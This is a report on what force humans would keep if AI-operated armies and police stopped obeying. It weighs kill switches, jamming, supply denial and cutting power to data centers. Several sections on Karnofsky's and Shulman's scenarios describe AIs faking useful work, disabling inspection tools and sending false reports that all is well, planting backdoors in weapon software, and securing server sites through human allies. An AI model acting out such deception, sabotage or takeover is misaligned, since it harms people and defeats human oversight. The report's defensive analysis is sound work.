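# What force humans would have left if AI-run armies and police stopped obeying

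## What it means for AI-run forces to stop obeying

An AI-operated force is a military or police force in which AI mainly runs the weapons, vehicles or command systems, and few people could take over the AI's work. No country appears to have one as of December 2026, though several are automating quickly. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry about what would follow a defection, in which all or a large part of the AI systems running such a force stop obeying their human commanders and pursue other ends.

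The definition's clause about people matters as much as its clause about machines. An air force whose drones fly themselves can lose them and go on fighting only if it has kept trained pilots and aircraft for them to fly. This is also why the definition avoids the phrase "autonomous weapon". Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the phrase means, and a force whose weapons officials all class as human-supervised could still be unable to fight once the software stops obeying.

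Defection differs from a malfunction, in which a machine fails at its task, and from a coup, in which machines obey a person who has no right to command them. Defection does not require hatred or a particular kind of mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a badly specified objective can produce catastrophic behavior without malevolence.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving a goal requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A commander whose force defects can still decide what should happen, and may still see the battlefield, but can no longer intervene through it. The paper also stresses that control has levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. A government might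 lose its army and keep enough power to protect its people, or even to defeat the army it lost. Any means of force people could still use for that purpose is a residual option. Candidates include disabling individual machines, cutting their power or communications, and using nuclear weapons or old rifles.

### Who runs the weapons in late 2026

In the United States, people still run the military, and the Pentagon treats slow automation as the problem to solve. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability. The Pentagon has until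 January 7 to send the president its choice of a first permanent commander. Congress still has to authorize the command, and the services are only now receiving instructions on career fields for robotics. Vincent writes that technical and structural obstacles have hindered the adoption of cheap drones in large numbers.

American policy also formally keeps a person involved. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define it in a draft defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that human operators can supervise the systems, that someone can intervene or terminate an operation, and that a fail-safe allows manual control.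 It would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI elsewhere. These provisions would help with ordinary failures, but they are less certain to help after a defection, because a termination command works only if the machine still executes it.

Ukraine has gone further under the pressure of war. Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that machines increasingly hold its front line. These machines need not be run by AI, since a remotely piloted vehicle replaces the infantryman but still has a human pilot. But Ukraine's military already uses AI for many battlefield jobs, including flying drones at targets, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). A senior Ukrainian official quoted there expects AI systems to join into unified networks that speed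 up decisions in the coming years. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Russia also uses AI-powered drones, and that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warns that software may start to take the lead in combat decisions in 2027.

How much the software already does alone is harder to determine. *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026), by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognize targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Yet Vasyl Martyshchenko's 2026 Radio Svoboda report on Ukrainian units, *"Found It, Hit It. Now Without an Operator"*, takes its title from a description of a strike that needed no operator. Both are probably right, because a weapon can have enough on-board autonomy (the ability to navigate, choose targets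 or attack using only the computer it carries) to finish an attack by itself while people still decide where to fight and send the weapon there.

None of these forces is fully AI-operated. If their AI failed, they would fight worse, perhaps much worse in Ukraine, but they would still have people who could fight.

### The unplugging objection

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considers who would win a conflict between AIs and humans in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumes that AIs would turn on people rather than arguing for it. The AIs he imagines have roughly human skills, and their advantage is their number, starting at several hundred million copies.

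In the essay, AIs get their weapons through ordinary commerce. People build AIs in huge numbers because they are profitable, and the systems spread into company decision-making, cars, robots, and perhaps military drones and aircraft. Scattered incidents occur, but none is bad enough to make the world stop using AI. Most of the systems behave well until they see a real chance of winning, much as a discontented population avoids local uprisings that are bound to fail.

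Karnofsky writes that if everyone could see that the AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers they run on, and the number of AIs would fall drastically. But he argues that the AIs would prepare for this by finding somewhere safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters", and he suggests several ways they could get one. Human allies, won over by promises or threats, could rent servers and buy property in their own names. AIs inside a company could appear to their owners to be doing useful work while using the company's machines for other purposes. AIs that already operate many drones and other military equipment could defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government that would help them do so. Such a site might then become dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate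 to attack many small countries today.

Karnofsky offers the details of his reply as speculative examples of how things might go. Renting property through allies and faking useful work both take time, and the AIs would succeed only if nobody noticed, or at least nobody acted, in the meantime. Against AIs that had barely begun to prepare, his concession about concentrated servers would matter a lot. But defending territory with weapons that AIs already operate needs no secrecy. The strength of the unplugging objection therefore depends mostly on how much of the arsenal AIs run when the trouble starts.

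### The order that goes unanswered

In 2023 the researcher Carl Shulman described the far end of that range to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. A government gives its largely automated military an order, and the military does not carry it out. People can do nothing against it by force. The military may be only months old, because robotic factories can build robots and more robotic factories very fast.

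In Shulman's account, the decisive loss comes much earlier and happens inside computers. Every tool that people use to train, inspect and restrict an AI is software, so AIs that could take over the servers they run on could disable those tools and keep sending back reports that all is well. People would have lost hard power without knowing it. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the sensing part of the loop fails first, and people discover that intervention has failed only when they try to intervene.

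Shulman argues that rivalry would drive governments to build such a military. A great power that sat out a robotic build-up would be helpless against one that went through it. A country with a lead of a year or two can hold back, but once others catch up, mutual distrust pushes each of them to build, so the AIs need only wait while people supply the factories.

Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give a single AI access to every robot. Shulman replied that nobody would need to, since AIs would have designed the robots' software to be vulnerable from the bottom up. Patel then cited Ken Thompson, a creator of the UNIX operating system, who used his Turing Award lecture to explain how a programmer could hide a back door in the tools that build other programs. Patel overstated this precedent by saying that Thompson had access to every UNIX machine. The precedent supports the idea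 that inspection can miss a flaw planted deep enough, but it does not show that one flaw could be present in every weapon from every manufacturer. Shulman's scenario assumes that AIs have subverted all the AI in the chain, including whatever people use to check the rest. A military that kept some design work and some inspection outside that chain would be in a better position than the one he describes.

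Shulman distinguishes this outcome from one in which the AIs move sooner, and people's options depend heavily on which of the two they face.

If AIs defected early, there would be few robots, and people would still operate most weapons. Most of the chips and machines that run AI systems would be in a limited number of giant server farms that people can identify, and Shulman accepts that people could still physically destroy them. The AIs would rely on methods that require knowledge more than equipment, such as cyberattacks, stealing money, making deals with lagging states, or threatening to use a bioweapon to deter an attack on the servers. Defecting this early looks like a poor choice for them, but Shulman says it could happen because some AIs might expect a newer generation to replace them, and any delay risks discovery.

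In a late defection, machines do most of the work of industry and war. Shulman argues that the AIs would not need a formal robot army, because they would operate the factories that could produce one. People who wanted to destroy the servers would first have to get past the weapons guarding them, using whatever arms humans still operated. He also argues that an armed insurgency would have no chance against AIs in that position.

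Much then depends on whether AI systems are self-sufficient, meaning they can keep their own power, repairs and chip supply going without human workers. Until they are, humans have some protection, because wrecking the human economy would eventually ruin the AIs too. Shulman says that rebuilding industry from a small surviving stock of equipment would be a very extreme technological demand because chip supply chains are so long, though he thinks sufficiently advanced technology might meet it.

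"Early" and "late" describe conditions in a country rather than dates, and a country could be late in one respect and early in another. Its air force could be mostly automated, for example, while its power stations still need human crews. A defection in late 2026 would be early, judged by who operates the weapons. If Shulman is right about the pace of robotic industry, a country could go from early to late in less time than the Pentagon has allowed for setting up its new command.

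### What "just switch it off" assumes

Sienicki and Sienicki treat the off switch as a real safeguard. Where a model runs on known machines, people can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or shut down the hardware, and in many settings that is enough. But the argument that people can always do this assumes that they identify the danger in time, that it sits in components they can reach, and that they can interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

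The danger is hard to identify in time because testing can miss behavior that appears only in real use, and because AI systems make more decisions, faster, than people can inspect. Even a working off switch can fail to prevent harm if people use it too late. Once other systems or people have acted on harmful outputs, shutting down the source prevents further damage but does not undo the earlier damage. Automatic limits can help because they act before anyone understands what has gone wrong.

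AI services often run as many copies across several data centers, organizations and countries. Shutting down one copy stops the wider activity only if the other copies depend on it or people can stop them too.

Dependence is the greater hazard. If finance, logistics or medicine relies on an AI system, an organization may keep the legal authority and physical access to shut it down but find doing so too disruptive. Sienicki and Sienicki do not conclude that control is hopeless. Independent fallback systems and people who have kept their skills make a shutdown less disruptive. Spare capacity also keeps essential services running during a shutdown, but spare copies of the dangerous system make it harder to shut down.

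Their analysis covers AI systems of every kind, most of them unarmed. An army that has defected can also shoot at anyone who tries to shut it down. Adapted to that case, the assumptions about access and hazard become three tests, all of which apply to every option humans would have left.

An option passes the control test if people would still have it after the AI systems defect. Legal authority matters much less than whether people can physically carry out the action when the AI systems around them refuse to help or actively resist, and whether the equipment is free of the hidden subversion that Shulman describes.

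An option passes the reach test if it would stop enough of the AI's activity to matter. The test follows from the distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Destroying a hundred drones is a success in a battle, but it matters little if a factory replaces them by the end of the week.

An option passes the relative harm test if it would damage the AI's ability to act more than people's ability to survive and respond. Heavy human losses do not rule an option out by themselves, since the alternative may be permanent defeat. A blackout that ended the AI's activity for good might be worth a winter of severe hardship. A blackout that left the servers running on their own generators while hospitals and radios lost power would fail the test, even if it killed fewer people. The test also matters because, as Chin and colleagues argue, people can lose control through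 disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. A badly chosen act of resistance could therefore complete the loss of control that began when the forces stopped obeying.

Whether people identify the danger in time affects all three tests, so it is not a separate one. An option that passes while people still run most of the weapons may fail a few months later, when they no longer have that option or when the AI no longer needs what the option would destroy.

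## Disabling the weapons themselves

Drones and armed ground robots cannot fight for long on what they carry. People who still controlled their outside support after a defection could withhold it. This would be the most direct option humans had left, because it targets the machines doing the shooting and leaves power stations and networks alone.

A weapon depends partly on information. Its orders arrive over a control link, the radio, satellite or cable connection to whoever directs it. If the link fails, a remotely piloted machine may crash, hover or return home, depending on how its makers set it up. A weapon also uses satellite positioning to find its location, and without that it goes off course or misses unless it can navigate some other way. Many systems also check software keys, secret codes that prove an order or update comes from someone entitled to send it. If the owner revokes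 a weapon's keys, it should not start or accept a new mission.

An AI-run weapon also needs fuel or charge, ammunition, spare parts and someone to do the repairs. Withholding these works slowly, because although a small drone's battery lasts only minutes, a stock of ammunition can last weeks, and a machine will run for a while on worn parts. But the need for supplies is harder to engineer away than the need for signals. Better software can only stretch supplies, whereas engineers in Ukraine and Russia have spent several years building weapons that need no radio link or satellite signal.

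### Switches that the makers built in

The easiest method, if it worked, would be to use a switch already inside the weapon. Owners can revoke keys or send a shutdown command. Test ranges have long required rockets and some large drones to carry a flight termination system, a separate receiver that brings the vehicle down or destroys it when a safety officer sends the signal.

Revoking a key or sending a shutdown command works only if the weapon's own software acts on it. An AI that wrote the software could leave the check out, or write one that works throughout testing but not afterward. The switch would then fail the control test, even though people still held the codes. Flight termination is harder to subvert because the receiver traditionally has its own power and wiring, but that helps little if an AI designed the receiver too.

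Maintenance matters as much as design, because any software update could compromise a weapon that was safe on delivery. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that target-recognition software needs continuous updates as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. Ukrainian developers also encrypt the software on their drones so that Russia cannot copy it. If an AI held the encryption keys, the weapons' owners would be unable to find out what the weapons were going to do.

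CSIS also describes developers selling autonomy as a small add-on module, a chip with software and sometimes a camera, that fits small drones, long-range drones and gun turrets on ground robots. One bad module could therefore turn up in many kinds of weapon. But *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that the modules that guide Ukrainian drones in the last part of an attack sit alongside the standard flight electronics rather than replacing them. Mechanics could presumably remove the modules from drones in storage and have aircraft that a person can fly.

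The switches for disabling the weapons might not work if AIs had subverted the weapons' software from the start. In Patel's interview, Shulman reasons that his scenario requires a hidden failure of computer security, because if people had seen an AI piloting robots to shoot humans, they would have trained the behavior out of it. For every switch in the arsenal to be fake, that failure would have to happen before anyone writes the weapons' software and go unnoticed for as long as the weapons are being built.

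If the failure comes later, the shutoff switches on weapons designed before it will be free of sabotage until an AI next updates those weapons. If people notice the failure, they can freeze updates, go back to older versions and start removing modules. The AIs would then probably defect early.

Shulman argues that a failure could stay hidden because computer security is much worse than physical security, intelligence agencies keep large stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and AIs could pass messages in forms that people would not recognize. But he also points out that a plotting AI has to keep doing good work wherever people can check it, including, in his example, writing convincing plans for suppressing a robot rebellion. He thinks this makes the plotters' position far harder than that of any human conspirators in history. People can also stage false opportunities to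 misbehave and see which systems take them. In 2023 he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. That estimate covers every route to a takeover, so the chance of this one must be lower.

I would not conclude from this that built-in switches are useless.

Humans would lose almost nothing by trying the shutoff switches, and in an early defection many would probably work. But nobody could know beforehand which ones, and a switch that passes every inspection may be the one an AI sabotaged most carefully. A government could reasonably count on a switch only if people designed it and its signal reaches the engine without passing through software maintained by AI.

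### What jamming can stop

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise. It needs no cooperation from the weapon's software, so an AI cannot defeat it merely by ignoring an order. The war in Ukraine has tested jamming on a very large scale. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, says drones now carry out more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

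For roughly the first two years of the war in Ukraine, jamming worked very well. In 2023 the British think tank RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, including those lost to counter-drone weapons other than jammers (Forces News, *Ukraine losing 10,000 UAV drones a month as it battles Russia*). In *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026), a front-line operator says his side lost 15 Mavics, commercial Chinese scouting drones, in a single day. In 2022 a Ukrainian sea-drone mission failed when the boats lost their connection near Crimea.

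Jamming also made satellite-guided weapons less accurate. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, fell from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Ukrainian military data in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* show a similar decline for GMLRS, a guided rocket. Nearly 70% of the rockets hit their targets in 2022, around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8% in 2025. Russian air defenses also improved over those years, so jamming does not account for the whole decline.

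Both armies then found ways around it. The simpler one is the fiber-optic drone, which unrolls a thin glass thread that carries its video and commands, leaving no radio signal to jam. Russia took Ukraine by surprise when it adopted these drones on a large scale in 2024, and in January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief still described his side as "catching up" (Ukrainska Pravda, *Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026). The Ukrainian military received 374,000 fiber-optic drones through its main procurement agency in 2025, and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front*, 2026). By September they made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, *20% to 70%*, 2026). A Ukrainian drone operator quoted by Gwara Media (2026) said that 90% of Russian drones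 in his part of the Kharkiv region were fiber-optic, with cables up to 50 kilometers long.

A control cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to steer, and other drones can cut it by flying across it. Because the cable's length is limited, an AI that directed drones this way would need a launch site within a few dozen kilometers of the target, and people could attack that site. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* reports that Ukrainian forces already attack Russian drone teams' launch sites.

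The other way around jamming is on-board autonomy. In the most common version, a pilot picks a target and the drone's computer locks onto its image, then steers the last few hundred meters even if the link is lost. CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. These drones were rare in 2024, when Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. In April 2026, a Ukrainian programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that existing autonomy still covered single tasks, such as tracking or final guidance, and not a whole mission.

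The clearest test so far of jamming against self-guided drones took place over Kyiv this week. Ukraine protects the city from Russia's Shahed long-range attack drones with one zone that jams satellite guidance and another that jams radio control. Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser, says both work, but Shaheds that guide themselves keep coming, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. The attack on December 2 killed at least nine people and injured 49. Beskrestnov also says the drones now hit the city "practically 'at random'", so the jamming apparently made them much less precise. That loss of precision would matter much more against an AI that needed to destroy particular things, such as a jamming station or a command post, than against one trying to frighten a city into giving up.

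Jamming might do more against a defecting force than the Kyiv case suggests, because the models on board its weapons may be small. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of data so that they run on cheap chips. Such a model can follow a truck, but it cannot plan a campaign or decide whom to obey. The AI doing the planning would have to be somewhere else, and it would need a link to send its weapons anywhere new. If that link were jammed, the weapons would finish the attack they had begun and then receive no further orders. Jamming becomes less useful as more capable models fit on board. Shulman expects that they will, because a model that runs a piece of military equipment can leave out most of the knowledge in a general-purpose model.

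People might also not control the jammers when they needed them. Jammers disrupt friendly radios as well as hostile ones, and Kostiuk and colleagues write that armies have to coordinate their use down to the platoon. They also recommend jammers that choose their own frequencies, because human-programmed ones may soon be too slow. A force that followed this advice would fight better against Russia, but it would also give its AI control of the equipment that people would need if the AI defected.

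### A unit that gets no more deliveries

Even a drone that can't be jammed needs fresh batteries. Small scout drones at the front return about every 15 minutes to change theirs, according to Sweijs and colleagues, so keeping one in the air all day takes 96 flights. If the soldiers who change the batteries walk away, the unit loses its view of the battlefield within about 15 minutes. An AI-run unit could keep its drones flying longer only if it had machines to change the batteries.

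Suppose it does, and people stop all deliveries to it. It has 500 single-use attack drones, a generator with fuel for ten days of fighting, and ten armed ground robots. A tenth of the robots still running break down each day, and nobody repairs them. These figures are invented, but the rate of drone use has some basis. The Warsaw institute OSW (2025) estimates that a Ukrainian brigade needs around 2,500 small attack drones a month, or 83 a day, although brigades use only several hundred a month. CSIS found that a strike typically took eight or nine drones without autonomous navigation and one or two with it. At those rates, hitting about ten targets a day would take 83 ordinary drones or about 15 AI-guided ones.

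| Days of fighting since the last delivery | Drones left without AI guidance | Drones left with AI guidance | Days of generator fuel left | Ground robots still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 250 | 455 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 | 410 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 350 | 0 | 3 |

Without AI guidance, the unit runs out of drones on the sixth day. AI guidance would make them last about a month, but the generator stops on the tenth day and leaves 350 of them with no way to recharge. The software that defeats jamming therefore also makes the supply of drones last longer, and energy and repair become the limit. In practice the unit would weaken unevenly, and losing its scouts would hurt it long before it ran out of attack drones.

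The table counts days of fighting, but an AI need not fight every day. Soldiers under siege have to eat whether they fight or not, while machines that switch themselves off use almost nothing. A cut-off unit could therefore wait for weeks and still have most of its strength when people came to collect it. Denying supplies would limit how much such a unit could fight in total but have little effect on when it fought.

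An automated depot changes the result far more than a larger initial stock would. If machines at a nearby depot could store 5,000 drones, charge them, replace broken parts and send everything forward, an AI-guided unit could keep hitting ten targets a day for about eleven months, provided that fuel and parts lasted as long. If a working factory supplied the depot, the unit could continue with no obvious end. According to Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council (2026), the country's industry can make more than 8 million of these small attack drones a year, or about 22,000 a day. One day's output would supply the unit for four years.

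No such depot seems to exist yet, though parts of one do. Ukraine increasingly relies on ground robots to carry supplies to the front (Euromaidan Press, 2025). Kostiuk and colleagues report that most of these robots still need constant maintenance and a person to drive or closely supervise them, and that units typically have two or three robots for every 30 soldiers. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered every machine remotely, and the surviving robots returned behind Ukrainian lines. Factories also depend on human workers and imported parts, and Ukraine buys many of its motors, magnets, batteries and chips from China.

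### Withholding supplies and fighting for them

The war also shows how losing supplies weakens a force. In the Russian region of Kursk, fiber-optic drones damaged or destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian vehicles in a few weeks and helped make the Ukrainian position there unsustainable, according to the Atlantic Council and Euromaidan Press. The Ukrainians withdrew in March 2025. Near the city of Pokrovsk that July, Russia was hitting two or three vehicles a day on one supply road, and ISW, an American research group that tracks the war, reported that soldiers had to carry supplies in on foot. Ground robots would have more trouble improvising like that.

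However, Russia needed a great many drones to do this, and people whose drones had just defected would struggle to copy it. They could much more easily refuse to hand over supplies they already hold, and this is where early and late defection differ.

In an early defection, withholding supplies passes the control test because people drive the trucks, charge the batteries and run the workshops, and they can stop. It has a fair chance of passing the reach test too, at least against forces in the field, although anything already loaded and fueled could do serious damage first. Its weak point is probably deception. If AI also runs the logistics software, a driver may receive an ordinary-looking delivery order and not know whom it serves, and Shulman expects AIs to hire people under false pretenses. Crews would need to know that a defection had happened and have a way to check orders without the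 computer. Jamming would help in the meantime, especially against weapons whose on-board models are still small, as nearly all are in late 2026.

In a late defection, the AI would control the depots and workshops, and people would have to fight their way to them. Built-in switches would be least trustworthy then, because AIs would have written most of the software. The weapons could also choose new targets without a communications link. People might still disable many individual machines, but if automated factories were replacing them at anything like Ukraine's present rate of production, this would fail the reach test until someone stopped the factories or the computers that run them.

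## Cutting power to data centers or destroying them

Most of the computers that could direct a defecting army, or the factories supplying it, are in data centers, warehouses full of chips that can draw as much electricity as a city. People could stop those chips by cutting their power or destroying them. Chips that lose power work again as soon as it returns, so a government could reverse a shutdown it ordered on a false alarm, but an AI could also reverse one by finding another power supply. Destroyed chips would have to be replaced, and replacements are scarce. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, will probably last at least through the end of 2027, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency.

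### How long a data center outlasts a blackout

When the grid fails, batteries or flywheels power a data center for the first moments. They store too little energy for a long outage, so fuel-burning generators have to take over, as Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Know the electrical, power components in a data center* advises designers. Diesel generators reach full power in 8 to 12 seconds, and gas generators in 15 to 30 seconds or more, according to *Diesel vs Gas Generator*, an undated technical guide. The generators can then run only as long as they have fuel. Diesel stored on site lasts 24 to 72 hours or more by the same guide's estimate, which is only a rule of thumb. Operators that mainly train models sometimes install less backup, because a training run can resume from its last saved state.

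Data centers switch to backup power automatically, and this works on a very large scale. Mark Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that on July 22, 2026, after a fault on a single transmission line, numerous data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power and took roughly 3,000 megawatts of demand off the grid. If a government had cut grid power to those buildings to stop an AI, most of the computers would presumably have kept running.

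Backup diesel generators would not keep data centers running for long without fuel deliveries. Judging by the fuel use of large generators, a 100-megawatt site at full power would burn about 600,000 liters a day, or some 18 tanker loads. An AI running on such generators would need drivers and fuel depots, just as a cut-off drone unit does. But it could ration fuel more easily than a hospital, which has much less it can switch off. If the AI shut down nine-tenths of its chips, three days of fuel would last about a month, provided the power used for cooling fell in proportion.

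The table compares data centers with the things people need most. The figures for homes, water and hospitals are rough and apply to the United States. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has long asked them to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but a hospital can have such a plan without having 96 hours of fuel.

| Facility | Backup when the grid fails | Roughly how long it lasts |
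|---|---|---|
| Most homes | None | No time at all |
| Town water system | Water already in tanks, plus generators at some pumps | About a day, longer with generators |
| Hospital | Diesel generators | One to four days |
| Data center with all its chips running | Diesel generators | One to three days |
| Data center with a tenth of its chips running | The same diesel | Ten days to a month |
| Data center with its own gas plant | Gas from a pipeline | As long as the gas flows |

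In a general blackout, homes would go dark at once, and taps might run dry before a data center with plenty of generator fuel stopped. After the first few days, the outcome would depend on who controlled the fuel. If people still ran the depots, they could send every truck to hospitals and waterworks and none to the data centers, and the blackout might eventually stop the AI. If the AI ran the depots, or could deceive the people who did, it could send all the fuel to the data centers instead.

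### Data centers with their own power plants

A data center that makes all its own electricity does not need the grid, and many developers now plan to build them this way because a grid connection can take years. *Bypassing the Grid*, Michael Thomas's analysis for the research firm Cleanview, covers 59 such projects in the United States. Their planned generating capacity totals about 90 gigawatts, and they represent more than a quarter of the country's planned data center capacity.

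Only about 2 gigawatts of it were running in mid-2026, at four projects, and one company's sites accounted for three-quarters of that. About 60% of the planned capacity has only been announced or is in early planning. Thomas expects roughly 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 by the end of 2027, depending largely on permits and construction. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, also counted 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power in March, but its count was worldwide. About 114 gigawatts were planned, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

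The IEA is more cautious about the plans. Its satellite tracking shows that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power worldwide by 2030. It projects that all data centers together will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, an average of about 108 gigawatts. Most data centers would therefore still need the grid in 2030, and the agency says most would prefer grid power.

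The AI's most important computers could still be at sites with their own power plants, since the companies building such plants include those with the largest sites. Such a plant would also be hard to stop by breaking a few machines. The IEA calculates that, to cover swings in demand and keep the supply reliable, a site relying on its own gas power must build 30% to 70% more capacity than it needs.

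Unlike diesel generators, gas generators normally store no fuel on site, so they stop when the pipeline is cut off. People who controlled the gas network could shut down a data center this way without touching its generators. They would have to cut the gas close to the site, because the same network heats homes and fuels public power stations. A data center with its own plant depends less on the grid, but it will not be self-sufficient while people run the gas wells and make the spare parts.

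### Disconnecting one site or bringing down a grid

On March 1, 2026, firefighters in the United Arab Emirates shut off both the power supply and the generators at an Amazon data center after something struck the building and started a fire, according to the technology news site 404 Media. They could cut the power because they could reach the building and nobody there wanted to stop them.

Remotely disconnecting a data center from the grid would not shut it down if it had working generators. A Texas law passed in June 2025 lets the state's grid operator disconnect users larger than 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress. To stop a site running on generators, people would have to go in, or wait outside and block fuel deliveries until the fuel ran out.

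Disconnecting many sites at once would also disturb the grid that everyone else uses, because power stations would suddenly be producing more power than customers were drawing. NERC oversees the reliability of the North American grid, and its *Incident Review* describes an earlier case in which data centers switched to backup power. The grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle, and operators had to take equipment out of service to bring the voltage back down. That disturbance was small, but the July event in Virginia was a warning about bigger ones. An order to disconnect the largest AI data centers all at once would remove perhaps 12 to 16 gigawatts, four or five times as much as in the July event, though from several grids. Operators could avoid most of the trouble by disconnecting sites in stages and turning down power stations to match,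 if they had planned for it and had enough time.

Even so, disconnecting individual sites is much better than shutting down a regional grid, as long as people can reach the sites. People lose the services those computers provide and little else. A grid shutdown cuts power to everyone the grid serves, and the buildings with the best backup, including data centers, lose it last. A later section covers how many people a long blackout would kill, but judging by duration alone, a grid shutdown looks likely to fail the relative harm test unless people firmly control the fuel.

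In a late defection, AI-controlled weapons might guard the data centers and keep utility crews out. AI might also run the grid's control software, so a command to disconnect a data center would go through the AI it was meant to stop. Grid workers could still operate many switches by hand, as long as utilities keep people who know how.

### How concentrated the chips are

Whether people could destroy enough compute to matter depends on how much of it is in known locations. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a project that locates large sites using satellite images and building permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, at 86 sites. The project has since grown to 99 sites, whose chips can draw 15.7 gigawatts. Including cooling and other equipment, the sites can draw 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

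Judging by those numbers, a good part of the world's AI is easy to find. The biggest sites are also growing faster than people can hide them. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months. But a "site" here can be a group of buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart, so destroying one site could mean destroying many large buildings.

Destroying all 86 sites in September would have left 56% of the world's AI compute intact, and that remainder is harder to shut down. Some of it is in big data centers that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) leaves out because they opened before 2024. Much of it must be in smaller ones. Epoch's researchers say data centers using less than 100 megawatts are harder to find and can together add up to a significant amount of power.

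Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Switching off everything these five companies own would stop more compute than bombing every site on Epoch's list, and the companies know where their small data centers are. But they would need working control of their machines, which Shulman expects people to lose first.

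The companies best known for advanced AI used only a minority of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million "H100-equivalents" then, a unit that counts chips by their speed relative to Nvidia's H100. An AI that defected inside one company would therefore start with only a fraction of the world's compute. That would help people at first, but the AI could later move to the other chips.

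### What the strikes on Amazon did

Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, after the United States and Israel had gone to war with it. Fortune (2026) reported that direct hits damaged two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon described structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from putting out the fires.

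Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building. Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this arrangement failed in the UAE region because the strikes disabled two of its three zones at the same time. Several major banks and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery service, reported outages. Amazon told affected customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move their work out of the Middle East.

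Amazon at first expected repairs to take several months, and some work in the UAE region continued normally in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. In April, a disruption in a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). The company was still working on the other two UAE zones. It said it would replace the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and give its Bahrain customers another update in early 2027.

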